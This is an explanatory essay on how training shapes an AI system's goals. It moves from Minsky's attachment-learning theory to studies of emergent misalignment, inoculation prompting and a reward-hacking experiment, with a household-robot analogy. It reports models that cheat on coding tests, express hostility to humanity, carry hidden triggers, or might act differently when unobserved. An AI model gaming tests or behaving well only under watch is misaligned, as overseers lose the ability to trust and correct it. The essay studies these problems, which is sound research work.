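Carol first tries a fork, which lets the mud slip through, and then a spoon, which works. She learns to use a spoon, but her goal is still to fill the cup. Next, a stranger tells her she is being naughty. She is frightened and runs to her mother. She may learn from this to avoid the place, but not much about mud. Then her mother scolds her for the mess, and Carol feels ashamed. Minsky suggests she now learns that she shouldn't have wanted to fill the cup. If her mother had praised her instead, Carol would have felt proud, and the goal would have become more important to her.

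Minsky calls a person to whom a child has become attached an *imprimer*. In his proposal, praise can raise a child's goal only if it comes from an imprimer. He offers an evolutionary reason for this. If praise from anyone could change a child's goals, strangers could get children to do whatever the strangers wanted, and children without a defence would be less likely to survive. *Attachment-Learning*, a section of his earlier book *The Society of Mind*, similarly distinguishes three kinds of signal: those that change a learner's methods, those that change how it describes a situation, and those that change its goals.

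This is a theory, not an experimental finding. Minsky wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had shown any part of the brain to be involved in such learning. An imaginary student in his text objects that compliments affect him even when they come from people he doesn't respect. Minsky replies that people can learn the same thing in several ways, and that learning through attachment would be only one of them.

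Most of the learning rules described so far do not make this distinction. A reprimand of −1 has the same effect on the robot whether it comes from the owner or from the flatmate who wants her desk. A designer could add a check on the source, which would help against people who try to steer a system for their own ends.

However, Minsky's proposal doesn't explain which lesson Carol will learn. She may conclude that her goal was wrong, but she still has to decide which goal her mother meant. It could have been playing with mud, getting her clothes dirty or letting her mother see them. If Carol settles on the last, the shame will have changed her values in a way her mother didn't intend.

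### When one fault spreads to others

Narrow training sometimes changes a language model's behaviour surprisingly broadly, even though the model has far more knowledge than the CoinRun agent to help it generalise sensibly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also became more likely to express hostility to humanity, among other faults. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general.

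In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with insecure code and with examples of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Training on very similar examples without the fault didn't have this effect. The researchers also found some emergent misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless, so the model can't simply have been extending a harmful habit. Tan and colleagues suggest that it treated the examples as signs of a malicious character.

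If a model generalises from what an example suggests about its character, a different explanation of the example should change what it learns. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a model on examples that each included an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then testing it without the instruction. They call this *inoculation prompting*.

The simplest test trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training examples included no special instruction, the model went on to answer other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it later answered without capitals, still often in Spanish. In another test, half the training answers were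 in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction to speak Spanish, it reliably answered in French.

### Inoculation as a form of blocking

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and a training example rewards Spanish. The push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gave Spanish. The same factor appears in the training of reward models. If the instruction raises P from 1% to 95%, 1 − P falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

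This is much like blocking, except that here the designer wants the effect. Kamin's rats learned little about the light because the noise already predicted the shock, and the model similarly develops little general tendency to speak Spanish because the instruction already predicts Spanish.

If the comparison is right, an instruction should work only when the model already connects it with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested something close to this. They first taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before.

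The wording also mattered for insecure code. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention them had no such effect. The broad instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes.

Earlier research had found that training on insecure code did less damage when the examples presented the code as educational. Tan and colleagues explain this as another case of inoculation. This case is also the closest to ordinary permission. If the owner says "You can throw away everything on my desk today" and the robot does, that is weak evidence that it is careless with people's belongings.

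*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), another paper with the same main title, trained a model with feedback that favoured answers that were both playful and brief. When the training instructions asked for brevity, the model later kept nearly all the playfulness it would otherwise have learned, but almost none of the brevity. In one case, the instructions asked for more of a trait than the feedback favoured, and the results suggested that training would then reduce the trait.

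These experiments support the reply that language can affect which lesson a model learns. Adding a sentence before the same answers changed what the model learned from them. But the designer has to know which fault to name. For instance, to protect against examples with a hidden trigger, the instruction had to mention some unusual token in the user's message. Calling the assistant evil was much less effective.

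Models inoculated against general malice also still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because the instruction targeted broad misbehaviour and not the narrow habit. More worryingly, the instruction "You write insecure code" could still make some of these models misbehave broadly, although it had not appeared in training. The models may therefore have learned to misbehave under certain conditions, and a test without those conditions would miss this.

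### Good behaviour learned with bad reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's username), describes an experiment in which making sure that every training example was good wasn't enough to avoid all this. The researchers told a language model to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the listed tests without solving the problem. They collected ten attempts at each task, kept only honest solutions and removed the instruction to cheat. Then they trained models on the remaining 146 examples.

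GPT-4o cheated more after this training, although every example it had learned from ended in an honest solution. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated often before, cheated less. But all the models cheated more than when trained on the same kind of examples with the instruction left in.

The likely explanation is that the models learned a preoccupation with tests from the reasoning in the examples, along with the honest answers. The model that wrote the examples mentioned a test in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. The effect also appeared in other models, so a purely hidden signal between identical models is unlikely to be the cause.

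Turner considers the result a success for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In the discussion below *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, one reader pointed out that the experiment tests a weaker claim. The reasoning was part of the text that the models learned to write, so it isn't very surprising that they wrote more of it. It doesn't follow that training strengthens whatever unwritten computation produced an answer, because a different computation could produce the same words.

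Other readers asked for a version trained on the answers alone, which would show how much of the effect came from the written reasoning, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable. Mislabelled examples are a less likely explanation. A language model did most of the checking, but the researchers also read many of the examples and removed two or three cheats it had missed.

One of the post's comparisons probably makes dishonest examples look less harmful than they are. In it, honest examples without the instruction to cheat produced nearly as much cheating as dishonest examples in ordinary training. But as a reader noted, ordinary training kept that instruction, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction limits how much cheating a model learns.

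The household robot could learn in the same way. Suppose it finds the owner's notes, considers whether she would notice if they disappeared, decides that she would, and leaves them. She thanks it for leaving them, but her thanks may also make it more likely to consider next time whether she would notice. If it then decides that she wouldn't, the same reasoning would lead it to throw the notes away.

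Azarbal also describes a beneficial use of this effect. The developer collects a model's answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model to give the same answers under instructions that tolerate it. For the robot, this would mean taking its decisions from days when its owner is watching and training it to make the same decisions on days when she isn't. The method depends on the robot behaving well when she is watching, and that is the only behaviour she can check.
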